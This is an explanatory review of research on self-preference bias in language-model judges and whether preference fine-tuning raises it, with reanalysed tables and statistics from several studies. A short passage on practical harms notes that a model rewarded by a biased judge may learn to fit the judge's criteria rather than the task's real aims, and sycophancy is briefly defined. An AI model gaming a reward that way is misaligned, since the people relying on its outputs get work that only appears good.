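# Whether preference fine-tuning increases self-preference in language-model evaluators

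## What does the question mean?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. Developers use these models to write answers and, increasingly, to grade them. A model used for grading is called a judge. It takes a question with one or two answers and returns a score or a choice. Judges often rate their own answers higher than an independent judge would, which researchers call self-preference. One of several proposed explanations is the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, particularly preference fine-tuning, in which the model learns from people's choices between answers.

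### From base model to assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. Given a question, for example, it may produce more questions. All later training is called post-training, and a base model that has gone through any of it is called a tuned model.

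Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the method that many later developers adapted. They hired 40 contractors to write example answers and trained GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI, to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The contractors then ranked several model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the tuned GPT-3 answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. The ranking, the reward model and the PPO stage together make up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

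People preferred the answers of the largest fine-tuned model, InstructGPT, to those of the same-sized GPT-3 about 85% of the time. But Ouyang and colleagues caution that the model had learned the stated preferences of one group, mostly their contractors and themselves.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) achieves a similar result without a reward model. It uses pairs of answers in which someone has marked one as better, and trains the language model to make that answer more probable relative to the other. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, Meta chose DPO for its Llama 3 models because it needed less computing than PPO at large scale and performed better. RLHF and DPO are both forms of preference fine-tuning. Many developers now add reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that must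 pass tests, where the reward comes from the check rather than from anyone's preferences.

A released model marked "Instruct", "chat" or "it" has usually been through several of these stages, which are hard to separate. For example, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical account, reports that models wrote much of the data for supervised fine-tuning, including over 2.7 million synthetic coding examples. Human annotations made up only 2.4% of the multilingual data. Another 18.8% came from rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the one to keep. For coding data, earlier versions of Llama 3 scored each answer 0 or 1 for correctness and for style, and at first the team kept only answers with full marks. Meta then trained the models further with DPO. For the previous generation, *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta ran rejection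 sampling only on the largest chat model and then trained the smaller ones on the selected answers.

So comparing a base model with its Instruct version measures the combined effect of all the post-training steps, not just the preference step. Even comparing the model just before and just after DPO would not fully isolate the effect of preferences, because a reward model had already helped choose the examples used in supervised fine-tuning.

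### How a language model judges

LLM judges commonly use two formats, which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, call pairwise comparison and single-answer grading. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers, and picks the better answer or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer at a time. Pairwise comparison requires many more judgments as models are added, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Single-answer grading requires fewer, but it can miss small differences, and its scores tend to change more with a different judge.

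Researchers often use the probabilities a judge assigns to the possible verdicts, not just the verdict it states. If the prompt asks for "A" or "B", the probabilities of those two tokens give a measure of the judge's confidence. Probabilities can also make single marks more precise. In *G-Eval*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) calculate the final score by averaging the possible marks from 1 to 5, weighting each by the probability the judge assigns to it. Base models can also act as judges, with some help. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) put two worked examples at the start of the prompt so that their base models would produce a verdict at all.

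Pairwise judges are prone to position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested this by generating two similar answers to each question with GPT-3.5 and showing them to judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2%, and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. The test was hard, since even people could not always tell the answers apart. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) finds the same sensitivity to order in recent judges that handle images as well as text.

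The most common remedy for position bias, according to *Judging the Judges* (2026), is to ask the judge twice with the order of the answers swapped. A strict version counts a win only if the same answer wins both times. A softer version averages the judge's probabilities over the two orders, which cancels the advantage of the first position but does not make the judge's preference any stronger. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) used the softer version. Swapping the order reversed the judge's choice in 25% of cases for GPT-4, 58% for GPT-3.5 and 89% for Llama 2. The Llama 2 result therefore depends almost entirely on small differences in probability between the two orders.

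### What counts as self-preference

Suppose a judge compares 100 of its own answers with another model's answers to the same questions, and picks its own 60 times. It may be favouring itself, or its answers may be better. To tell which, we need gold labels, meaning outside verdicts from people, a checkable solution or a panel of other models. If the gold labels award the judge 55 wins, its self-preference is the difference of five percentage points, which Chen and colleagues call the DBG score. If the gold labels had awarded it 60 wins, it would have shown no self-preference, and with 65 it would have underrated its own answers.

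The correction can change the sign of a result. Chen and colleagues paired Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a tuned model from Alibaba, with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Qwen as judge preferred its own answers in 52.3% of the comparisons, Llama as judge preferred Qwen's answers in 50.0%, and a panel of three other models preferred them in 54.5%. Qwen looks slightly biased toward itself when compared with Llama, but the panel's figure suggests that Qwen, if anything, underrated its own answers.

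Some definitions leave out this correction. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. Taken literally, that includes cases where the judge prefers its own outputs because they are better. Other papers use a different baseline. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, look only at pairs of answers that two strong outside models scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) measures how much more often a judge picks its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior answer from another model, because a judge that finds the task too hard will pick bad answers whichever model wrote them.

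The size of the effect depends heavily on how it is measured. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared GPT-4's verdicts with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models. Where people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time (1,852 of 1,960 cases). Where people preferred the rival's answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time (118 of 278). Wataoka and colleagues subtract the second rate from the first and report a bias of 0.52, the highest of the eight judges they tested. The same counts give a DBG score of only 2.3 points, because GPT-4 chose its own answer in 89.9% of the comparisons and people chose it in 87.6%. The two results differ because the DBG score lets GPT-4's 108 mistakes against its own answers cancel most of the 160 in their favour, whereas the other measure calculates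 a separate rate for each group of cases.

Self-preference in the strict sense is a judge's preference for its own text. A judge may also favour text from other models by the same developer. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies this family preference separately, using judges that never score their own outputs.

Leniency is one of three tendencies that are easy to confuse with self-preference. A lenient judge gives marks that are too high, whoever wrote the answer. *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024), a survey, cites earlier findings that language-model judges tend to give high scores, especially for text in languages such as Chinese and Japanese. A judge that gives nine out of ten to every mediocre answer, including its own, is lenient but does not show self-preference. Leniency that applies equally to both answers cancels out in a pairwise comparison.

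Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell text it wrote from text by others. A model can show this ability in an explicit report or through a change in its predictions. Panickssery and colleagues point out that a model can prefer its own text without recognising it. They use "self" to mean only that the same model wrote the text and judged it, whether or not the model has any notion of itself. Whether self-recognition contributes to self-preference is a separate, empirical question.

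Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, such as by agreeing with a user who says a faulty proof is sound. A judge that compares two unsigned answers isn't told which one the user prefers, so sycophancy could produce self-preference only indirectly, for example if training to please users also made the judge favor text that sounds like an assistant.

### How the problem came to light

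The first warnings came in 2023, soon after researchers began to use chat models as judges. In March, Liu, Iter and their co-workers ran their GPT-4 judge on news summaries written by freelance writers or GPT-3.5. The judge gave the GPT-3.5 summaries higher average scores even when people preferred the human ones. This was a preference for text from a closely related model rather than from the judge itself, and the people in the underlying study had hardly agreed with one another. Still, Liu and colleagues suggested a lasting explanation, that a model may apply the same criteria when it evaluates as when it writes.

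That June, Zheng and colleagues named the effect "self-enhancement bias", a term borrowed from social psychology. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. But GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also favoured some other models, and there was little data, so the team did not conclude that the bias was real. They added that a controlled test would be difficult because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

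By September, *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) had included "egocentric bias" in a wider set of tests, labelling the competing systems "Star" and "Square" so that the prompt gave no clue to authorship. In November, *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (Liu, Moosavi and Lin, 2023) examined an older kind of automatic evaluator, which scores a summary by the probability the underlying model assigns to it. These evaluators tended to favour summaries from their own model, and more so when writer and evaluator had the same size and the same fine-tuning. This was an early hint that fine-tuning affects what an evaluator favours, but the fine-tuning was supervised training on news summaries, so the result is not evidence about preference fine-tuning.

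Self-preference does practical damage when developers act on a judge's verdicts. Developers use judges to rank competing models, and a few undeserved points can put the judge's own model ahead of a close rival. They also use judges to select or label training data, as Meta did with Llama 3, and the bias can then reinforce itself. Liu, Iter and their co-workers had already warned that a model rewarded by such a judge may come to fit the judge's criteria rather than the real aims of the task. The problem does not seem to fade as models improve. Across 20 mainstream models, Yang and colleagues found that strong capabilities were often unrelated to low self-preference and sometimes accompanied higher self-preference.

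Preference fine-tuning could increase self-preference in several ways and reduce it in at least one. It could increase it by making a model's own answers highly predictable to it, if judges tend to reward predictable text. It could also teach the model to rate highly the same qualities it learned to produce, or make it so agreeable a judge that it misses faults, especially in answers that sound like its own. But tuning could reduce self-preference by making the judge more competent, since a judge that can tell which answer is better has less need to rely on its own preferences.

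## Do tuned judges favour their own answers more than base judges do?

The most direct evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who had the base and tuned versions of five models judge their own answers. They concluded that the tuned versions are no more biased than the base ones. Their figures support a weaker claim, that tuning has no consistent effect. Some judges favoured themselves more after tuning and others less, and the example the paper quotes is the model with the largest drop in self-preference.

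### How the experiment worked

The five models were Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B from Meta, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B from Alibaba, and Gemma-2-9B from Google. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The tuned versions were the developers' own releases, so the comparison measures the effect of all post-training, not just preference fine-tuning.

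Each model answered 500 requests drawn at random from AlpacaEval, a collection of typical requests to an assistant. Tuned models received the request directly, while prompts for base models began with three worked examples so that the models would answer the request instead of continuing the text. Every prompt set a 200-word limit because judges tend to favour longer answers.

The judge then compared its own answer with a rival's in both orders, and the answer with the higher average probability won. Only the base judges' prompts included worked judgments, and this difference had a modest effect. When the team added worked judgments to the prompts for three of the tuned judges, the share of wins they gave their own answers changed by 0.8 to 4.0 points.

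The models were paired in two main ways. Cross-developer pairs consisted of two models of similar size from different companies, either both base or both tuned. Own-version pairs consisted of a base model and its tuned version, and each judged the same two sets of answers.

A panel of three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, set the gold labels by majority vote. Any two panel members agreed on 80.9% to 86.5% of comparisons in the four model pairs where the team measured agreement. To check the panel, people compared answers from three model pairs on 100 requests. They agreed with the panel on 74% of the samples, and their overall win rates differed from the panel's by no more than three percentage points.

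The 74% agreement between people and the panel may cover only one of the three pairs, because an earlier preprint by Chen and colleagues gives the same figure for a single pair. The check could also easily miss a panel bias of several points, since 26% disagreement on 100 requests could produce a gap of up to ten points between their win rates by chance. None of the three pairs compared a base model with a tuned one.

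The score also depends on which models are on the panel. When Chen and colleagues left DeepSeek-V3 out for a separate experiment on writing style, the score of base Llama-3.1-70B against base Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.4 to 3.3 points, although the judge's own verdicts had not changed.

### Where the DBG score comes from

Chen and colleagues derive the DBG score from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning hidden scores into the probability of winning a comparison. Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the answers of models A and B to a request $x$, with A as the judge. If A gives them the scores $S_A(r_A)$ and $S_A(r_B)$, the probability that it prefers its own answer is

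$$P(r_A \succ r_B \mid x) = \sigma\big(S_A(r_A) - S_A(r_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%.

The derivation treats each score as the sum of the answer's true quality, $Q(r)$, and the judge's bias toward it. The judge has a bias $b_A$ toward its own answer and none toward the rival's. If $\delta = Q(r_A) - Q(r_B)$ is the gap in quality, the judge prefers its own answer with probability $\sigma(\delta + b_A)$, where an unbiased judge would prefer it with probability $\sigma(\delta)$. The DBG score is the average difference over all requests:

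$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\delta + b_A) - \sigma(\delta)\big].$$

When the bias is small and only weakly related to the gap in quality, the score is roughly $\mathbb{E}_x[\sigma'(\delta)] \cdot \mathbb{E}_x[b_A]$, where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the curve. The score is then proportional to the bias, but the constant depends on how evenly matched the two models are. The slope is largest, at 0.25, when the answers are equally good, and decreases as the gap in quality grows.

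The same bias adds less to a judge's DBG score when the two models differ in quality, as they do in own-version pairs. A bias of 0.5 adds about 12 points when the models are equally good. The panel gave base Llama-3.1-8B only 18.2% of the wins against its tuned version. If that gap in quality is the same on every request, a bias of 0.5 adds 8.6 points when the base version judges and 6.3 when the tuned version does. The tuned version's score also cannot exceed 18.2, because the panel already gave it 81.8% of the wins, while the base version's could reach 81.8. Cross-developer pairs are closer to even, so these effects are smaller for them.

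The model has no term for a judge that cannot tell which answer is better. A judge that guesses picks its own answer about half the time, which looks like self-preference when its own answers are worse. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* examines this problem in detail.

In practice, Chen and colleagues count winners instead of averaging probabilities, so a 51% preference and a 99% preference each count as one win. They note that this approximates the formula well when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. The approximation is worst when the judge is unsure, because a slight lean could then decide a large share of the comparisons.

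### Base models against their own tuned versions

Chen and colleagues base their conclusion on the own-version pairs and give Llama-3.1-8B as their example. The base version gave itself 43.8% of the wins, while the panel gave it 18.2%, for a DBG score of 25.6 points. The tuned version gave itself 82.0%, while the panel gave it 81.8%, for a score of 0.2. The other models did not all behave this way, so post-training does not appear to eliminate self-preference in general.

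Tuned judges did not favour their own answers more than base judges did. The table below covers all five own-version pairs on AlpacaEval. The win rates, in percent, are from a plot by Chen and colleagues. The scores and changes, in percentage points, are calculated from those rates.

| Model | Base: own verdict / panel | Base score | Tuned: own verdict / panel | Tuned score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
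| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.8 / 18.2 | 25.6 | 82.0 / 81.8 | 0.2 | −25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.8 / 27.5 | −10.7 | 68.1 / 72.5 | −4.4 | +6.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 33.6 / 16.6 | 17.0 | 90.8 / 83.4 | 7.4 | −9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17.7 / 21.9 | −4.2 | 83.5 / 78.1 | 5.4 | +9.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5.7 / 18.5 | −12.8 | 70.3 / 81.5 | −11.2 | +1.6 |

After tuning, the self-preference score fell for two models and rose for three. Even the two Llama models' scores moved in opposite directions. Both Qwen models underrated their own answers before and after tuning. Base Qwen2.5-72B gave its tuned version 94.3% of the wins, well above the panel's 81.5%, so it did not appear to favour its own text.

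The panel may also distort the scores for these pairs, because all three of its members are tuned models. If they favour the style of an assistant's answer more than its quality warrants, they will give the tuned version too many wins, which makes the base model's score too high and the tuned model's too low by the same amount. Correcting for a tilt of five points would leave almost no difference for Gemma, with 12.0 for the base version and 12.4 for the tuned one. Llama-3.1-8B would still drop from 20.6 to 5.2.

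Chen and colleagues also measured attention in the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Attention weights control how strongly a network draws on each part of its input text. Both versions gave more attention to the tuned model's answers, which the team attributes to their higher quality. But each version gave more attention to its own answers than the other version gave to those same answers. The pattern appears in the base model too, so post-training can't be its only source. The experiment didn't test whether the extra attention causes a favourable verdict.

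### Models against another developer's

Cross-developer pairs avoid the worst of these problems, because both answers come from the same stage of training and a panel's preference for tuned text should largely cancel out. The results on AlpacaEval tend in the opposite direction. This table has the same layout, and its scores and changes are again calculated from the plotted win rates.

| Judge | Rival | Base: own verdict / panel | Base score | Tuned: own verdict / panel | Tuned score | Change |
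|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.4 / 33.9 | 10.5 | 54.0 / 47.9 | 6.1 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | 60.6 / 45.7 | 14.9 | 61.0 / 48.6 | 12.4 | −2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 / 66.1 | 2.1 | 59.7 / 52.1 | 7.6 | +5.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3 / 54.3 | −6.0 | 66.0 / 51.4 | 14.6 | +20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 54.9 / 50.2 | 4.7 | 50.0 / 45.5 | 4.5 | −0.2 |
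| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B | 49.7 / 49.8 | −0.1 | 52.3 / 54.5 | −2.2 | −2.1 |

Four of the six scores fell, none by more than 4.4 points. The other two rose by more, and the average went up from 4.4 to 7.2. Without Gemma, the average would have fallen from 6.4 to 5.7. As a base model, Gemma underrated its own answers. After tuning, it gave itself 66.0% of the wins, while the panel gave it 51.4%. Gemma shares a developer with one panel member, Gemini-1.5-Flash. If that biased the panel towards Gemma, the tuned model's real self-preference would be higher than measured.

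Llama-3.1-8B's score changed little with tuning in these pairs. The base model scored 10.5 or 14.9, depending on the opponent, and the tuned model scored 6.1 or 12.4. When the two versions were paired with each other, the base model scored 25.6 and the tuned model 0.2, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of opponent.

Chen and colleagues also paired large and small models from the same family. Llama-3.1-8B's score against Llama-3.1-70B fell from 21.6 as a base model to 9.9 as a tuned one. Qwen2.5-7B's score against Qwen2.5-72B rose from 5.4 to 10.1. The two large models' scores stayed within four points of zero throughout.

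### How much of this could be chance

Chen and colleagues report no confidence intervals, but these can be estimated. On each request, the judge either agrees with the panel, counts a win for itself that the panel doesn't, or misses one that the panel counts. If judge and panel disagree on 30% of 500 requests, the standard error of a DBG score is about $\sqrt{0.30/500} = 0.024$, or 2.4 points. The 30% is an assumption, a little above the 26% rate of disagreement between the panel and people. At 40%, the standard error would be 2.8 points.

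The change in score from base to tuned includes the error in both scores. For a cross-developer pair, the standard error of this change is about 3.5 points, so the change must be roughly 7 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. On AlpacaEval, only Gemma's rise of 20.6 points is significant. Qwen2.5-7B's rise of 5.5 points is not, and neither are any of the falls.

A change on own-version pairs must be larger to count, because the two scores share one set of gold labels and a wrong label pushes them in opposite directions. The threshold is between 8 and 10 points, depending on how often both judges disagree with the panel at once. Llama-3.1-8B's fall of 25.4 points is far above that threshold, while Gemma's fall of 9.6 and Llama-3.1-70B's rise of 9.6 are borderline.

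These estimates may be too optimistic. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which five language models each chose between human-written descriptions and descriptions by the same five models. The variance in win rates was about four times what random sampling of the trials would predict. Some of the excess came from a judge whose verdicts changed between runs. That should matter less in Chen and colleagues' experiment, which used settings that make the output repeatable. But if the same excess applied here, the standard errors would double, and a cross-developer change would need to reach about 14 points, which Gemma's rise would still do.

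Adding models would help detect self-preference more than adding trials. Żatuchin estimates that a design with five models and 200 trials for each combination of writer and judge has a 66% chance of detecting a five-point preference for a model's own text. Increasing the trials to 3,000 raises the chance to 85%, but using eight models with 200 trials raises it about as much.

### Truthfulness and translation

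Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other tasks, again with 500 examples each. In one, the judge had to pick the more truthful answer to questions from TruthfulQA, which tend to elicit common falsehoods from people and models. The other was German-to-English translation, using a set from the 2019 WMT translation competition. The scores below are calculated from the plotted win rates.

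| Judge | Rival | TruthfulQA: base | TruthfulQA: tuned | Translation: base | Translation: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 9.9 | 15.6 | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | 7.1 | 22.6 | 6.7 | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.8 | 10.5 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | −1.0 | 8.6 | −2.3 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 7.0 | 7.4 | 8.8 | 0.9 |
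| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B | 4.4 | 0.3 | −5.3 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Its other version | 22.1 | −1.3 | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Its other version | −3.3 | −0.2 | 4.9 | −4.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Its other version | 8.4 | 8.0 | 14.1 | −1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Its other version | 13.4 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Its other version | −25.5 | −5.1 | −2.4 | 1.1 |

The TruthfulQA results are the paper's best evidence that tuning increases self-preference. Five of the six cross-developer scores rose, three of them by more than the 7-point threshold: Llama-3.1-8B against Gemma by 15.5 points, Qwen2.5-7B by 11.3 and Gemma by 9.6. Qwen2.5-72B's score fell by 4.1 points. On translation, three scores rose and three fell, with one clear rise (Llama-3.1-8B against Gemma, 9.4 points) and one clear fall (Llama-3.1-70B, 7.9 points).

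The own-version pairs again show a different pattern. Llama-3.1-8B's large drop reappeared on TruthfulQA but not on translation, where its score rose slightly. Across all three tasks, the tuned judge's score was closer to zero than the base judge's in 13 of the 15 own-version comparisons. This could be because tuning makes a model a better judge, but it could also be because tuned judges and a panel of tuned models share the same tastes.

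Chen and colleagues also conclude that self-preference exists before post-training, and the evidence for this is stronger. The clearest case is base Llama-3.1-70B, which overrated itself against Qwen2.5-72B by 7.0 points on TruthfulQA and 8.8 on translation, both more than sampling error would explain. Guessing is unlikely to explain either result. A judge that guessed would give itself about half the wins, and the panel gave this model a little under half, so guessing would make it overrate itself by about 6 or 7 points at most. On translation it gave itself 52.2% of the wins, more than the 50% expected from guessing.

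### A check that does not need the panel

Both judges in a pair read the same answers, so they can be compared without gold labels. The share of wins a model gives itself, minus the share its rival gives it, equals the sum of the two DBG scores, and any error by the panel cancels out. This gap measures how far the two judges favour themselves relative to each other, but not which of them is responsible. Here is the gap for each cross-developer pair, in points, for the base judges and then the tuned ones.

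| Pair | AlpacaEval | TruthfulQA | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 → 13.7 | 9.1 → 26.1 | 3.3 → 8.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B | 8.9 → 27.0 | 6.1 → 31.2 | 4.4 → 11.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B | 4.6 → 2.3 | 11.4 → 7.7 | 3.5 → 0.4 |

After tuning, the gap widened in all six comparisons between small models and narrowed in all three between large ones. Three of the increases were 17 to 25 points, much too large to be sampling error. The decreases were all under 4 points and could easily be chance.

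This supports the hypothesis more than Chen and colleagues' summary does, at least for small models. But it rests on only two small-model pairs, both including Llama-3.1-8B. Small base judges may also guess more often, which would pull their verdicts toward an even split and hide any preference. Tuning could then widen the gap just by making the judges more decisive. This problem is less likely to affect the large-model pair, which shows no sign that tuning increases self-preference.

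### Other comparisons

As of October 2026, no other published study appears to use the base and tuned versions of the same model as judges of their own answers. The closest recent work, *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), follows OLMo-3 32B from the base version through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the sequence needed to isolate the preference step. But it measures how confidently the model predicts its own text compared with text from other models, and doesn't test which answer the model would choose as better.

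## What can make base and tuned judges look different when neither is biased?

The largest change between a base judge and its tuned version was in Llama-3.1-8B, whose DBG score fell from 25.6 points to 0.2. This could have happened even if neither version preferred its own answers. A base model that often can't tell which of two answers is better has to guess, and guessing alone can produce a high DBG score.

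### How guessing raises the score

Take an unbiased judge that guesses on a share $e$ of the requests and agrees with the gold labels on the rest. Its own answers deserve to win a share $g$ of the comparisons. A guess picks the judge's own answer half the time, so the judge gives itself $(1-e)g + 0.5e$ of the wins. Subtracting the share it deserves leaves

$$\text{DBG} = e\,(0.5 - g).$$

A judge that guesses has a self-preference score of zero if the two models are equally good. Otherwise, guessing makes the weaker model look biased toward itself and the stronger model look biased against itself.

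The panel gave base Llama-3.1-8B 18.2% of the wins against its tuned version. A judge that guessed every time would pick the base model's answer half the time, 31.8 points more often than the panel did. A judge that guessed on about 80% of the requests and otherwise agreed with the panel would show the 25.6-point gap that Chen and colleagues measured. The tuned version's gap of 0.2 points fits a judge that hardly ever guesses. On this reading, tuning made Llama a better judge and had no effect on any preference for its own text.

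Base and tuned judges can score differently even when they are equally competent and unbiased. If both versions guess on 20% of the requests, the base version would score +6.4 and the tuned version −6.4, a gap of almost 13 points. The panel preferred the tuned answers in all five pairs of base and tuned models, so guessing would make the tuned judge look less self-preferring than the base judge in every pair.

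Guessing on about half the requests would also account for base Gemma-2-9B's score of 17.0. But it can't explain why the other three base judges underrated their own answers. Those answers were the weaker ones, so guessing would have made the judges overrate them. Guessing also can't explain the positive scores of tuned Gemma and tuned Llama-3.1-70B, whose answers were the stronger ones.

Guessing can't, on average, raise the share of wins a judge gives itself above 50%. Base Llama-3.1-8B gave itself 60.6% of the wins against base Gemma-2-9B, while the panel gave it 45.7%. Pure guessing would have put its share at 50%, 4.3 points above the panel's figure, but the actual gap was 14.9 points. Over 500 requests, the sampling error on an even split is about 2.2 points, so luck is not a good explanation either.

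Still, some of that excess may be unrelated to authorship. Base Gemma judged the same answers and gave Llama 51.7%, also more than the panel did. The two base judges may share a preference that the panel doesn't, in which case the 8.9-point gap between them would remain to be explained.

Uncertainty can also make a weak preference look strong. If base Llama agreed with the panel on a fifth of the requests and picked its own answer on 64% of the rest, it would pick its own answer 60.6% of the time overall. Its preference on each request could be tiny, because a choice counts the same however small the margin.

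### A control for guessing

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, by Roytburg and colleagues, introduces a control for this problem called the Evaluator Quality Baseline. It compares how a judge treats its own bad answers with how it treats other models' bad answers to the same questions:

1. The judge compares its own answer with a reference model's answer, in both orders. The researchers record the average probability it gives its own answer.
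2. They keep only the questions on which the judge's answer lost, according to the gold label.
3. For each of these questions, they find substitutes, which are answers from other models that also lost to the same reference answer.
4. The same judge compares each substitute with the reference answer.
5. The researchers subtract the average probability the judge gave the substitutes from the probability it gave its own answer. They average this excess over all the questions and test whether it is greater than zero.

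If the judge is only guessing, it should give the substitutes about the same probability as its own answer, and the excess should be near zero. On AlpacaEval, tuned Llama-3.1-8B gave its own losing answers a probability of 39.1% and the substitutes 32.3%, so only 6.8 points depended on whose answer it was. Tuned Gemma-2-9B gave its own losing answers 43.5%, with an excess of 22.9 points, so guessing explains much less of its behaviour.

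Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier experiments, covering 37,448 queries. They reused the answers and gold labels that Chen and colleagues had released for AlpacaEval, TruthfulQA and translation. They also repeated Panickssery and colleagues' work on news summaries, but used a newer model, GPT-5.2, to produce the gold labels. The other two experiments used questions with checkable answers. One covered mathematics, general knowledge and programming, and the other tested whether paraphrasing an answer to a reading-comprehension question hides its author from the judge.

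On average, the control removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference. This figure matches the simple average of the reductions across 50 combinations of judge and task, excluding the news summaries. Some reductions exceed 100% because in those cases the judge gave its own losing answers less probability than the substitutes. Counting those as 100% lowers the average to about 85%.

The 89.6% is an average reduction in size, and about half of the findings (51%) remained statistically significant. A lay summary of *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* on the website of ICML 2026, which accepted the paper, describes the 89.6% as the share of reported instances without true self-preference, which is hard to reconcile with the 51%.

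The remaining excess varied widely by judge and task. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, only two of the 11 judges kept a significant excess. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, seven did, including all five Qwen models. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that post-training may have led these judges to favor certain styles of persuasion. That would support the idea that tuning increases self-preference, but the experiment can't test it, because every judge was a tuned model and base models appeared only as opponents.

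Those opponents include the judges' own base versions, and the results show that a judge can have a DBG score near zero and still favor its own answers. Tuned Llama-3.1-8B had a DBG score of 0.2 on AlpacaEval against its base version. But on the requests where the panel preferred the base version's answer, tuned Llama gave its own answer 11.6 points more probability than it gave the substitutes. The gap was 8.6 points for tuned Qwen2.5-7B and 32.5 points for tuned Gemma.

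The two measures can disagree because the DBG score subtracts one kind of mistake from the other. If a judge's answers deserve to win a share $g$ of comparisons, and it picks a share $u$ of its own losing answers and rejects a share $v$ of its winning ones, its score is $(1-g)u - gv$. Tuned Llama's answers deserved to win 81.8% of the time, so it could pick 40% of its losing answers and still score 0.2 percentage points if it rejected about 9% of its winning ones.

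Llama lost only about 91 of the 500 requests in this pair, so its excess of 11.6 points is based on few cases. If a base model wrote the substitutes, the comparison would measure the judge's preference for tuned text in general rather than for its own text.

Substitutes are the weak point of the method more generally. Two answers can lose to the same reference answer by very different margins, and a judge may reasonably rate the one that came closer higher. For GPT-4's news summaries, the substitutes came from the newer models Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B. GPT-4 gave its own losing summaries about 18 to 23 points less probability than theirs. Their summaries could have been better, so this gap is weak evidence that GPT-4 is biased against itself.

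A judge may also favour its own wrong answer because it repeats the mistake when judging. A model that answers a question with C will probably mark C as correct whoever wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by keeping only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over the three checkable tasks, Qwen2.5-72B's excess fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points, while Qwen2.5-32B's stayed at about 12. For these two models at least, shared mistakes don't seem to explain all of the excess.

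### Deserved and harmful self-preference

The mathematics, knowledge and programming experiment comes from *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* by Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that devised the DBG score. They tested how often judges prefer their own answers because those answers are right. Eleven tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. Every question had a checkable answer, so the team needed no panel.

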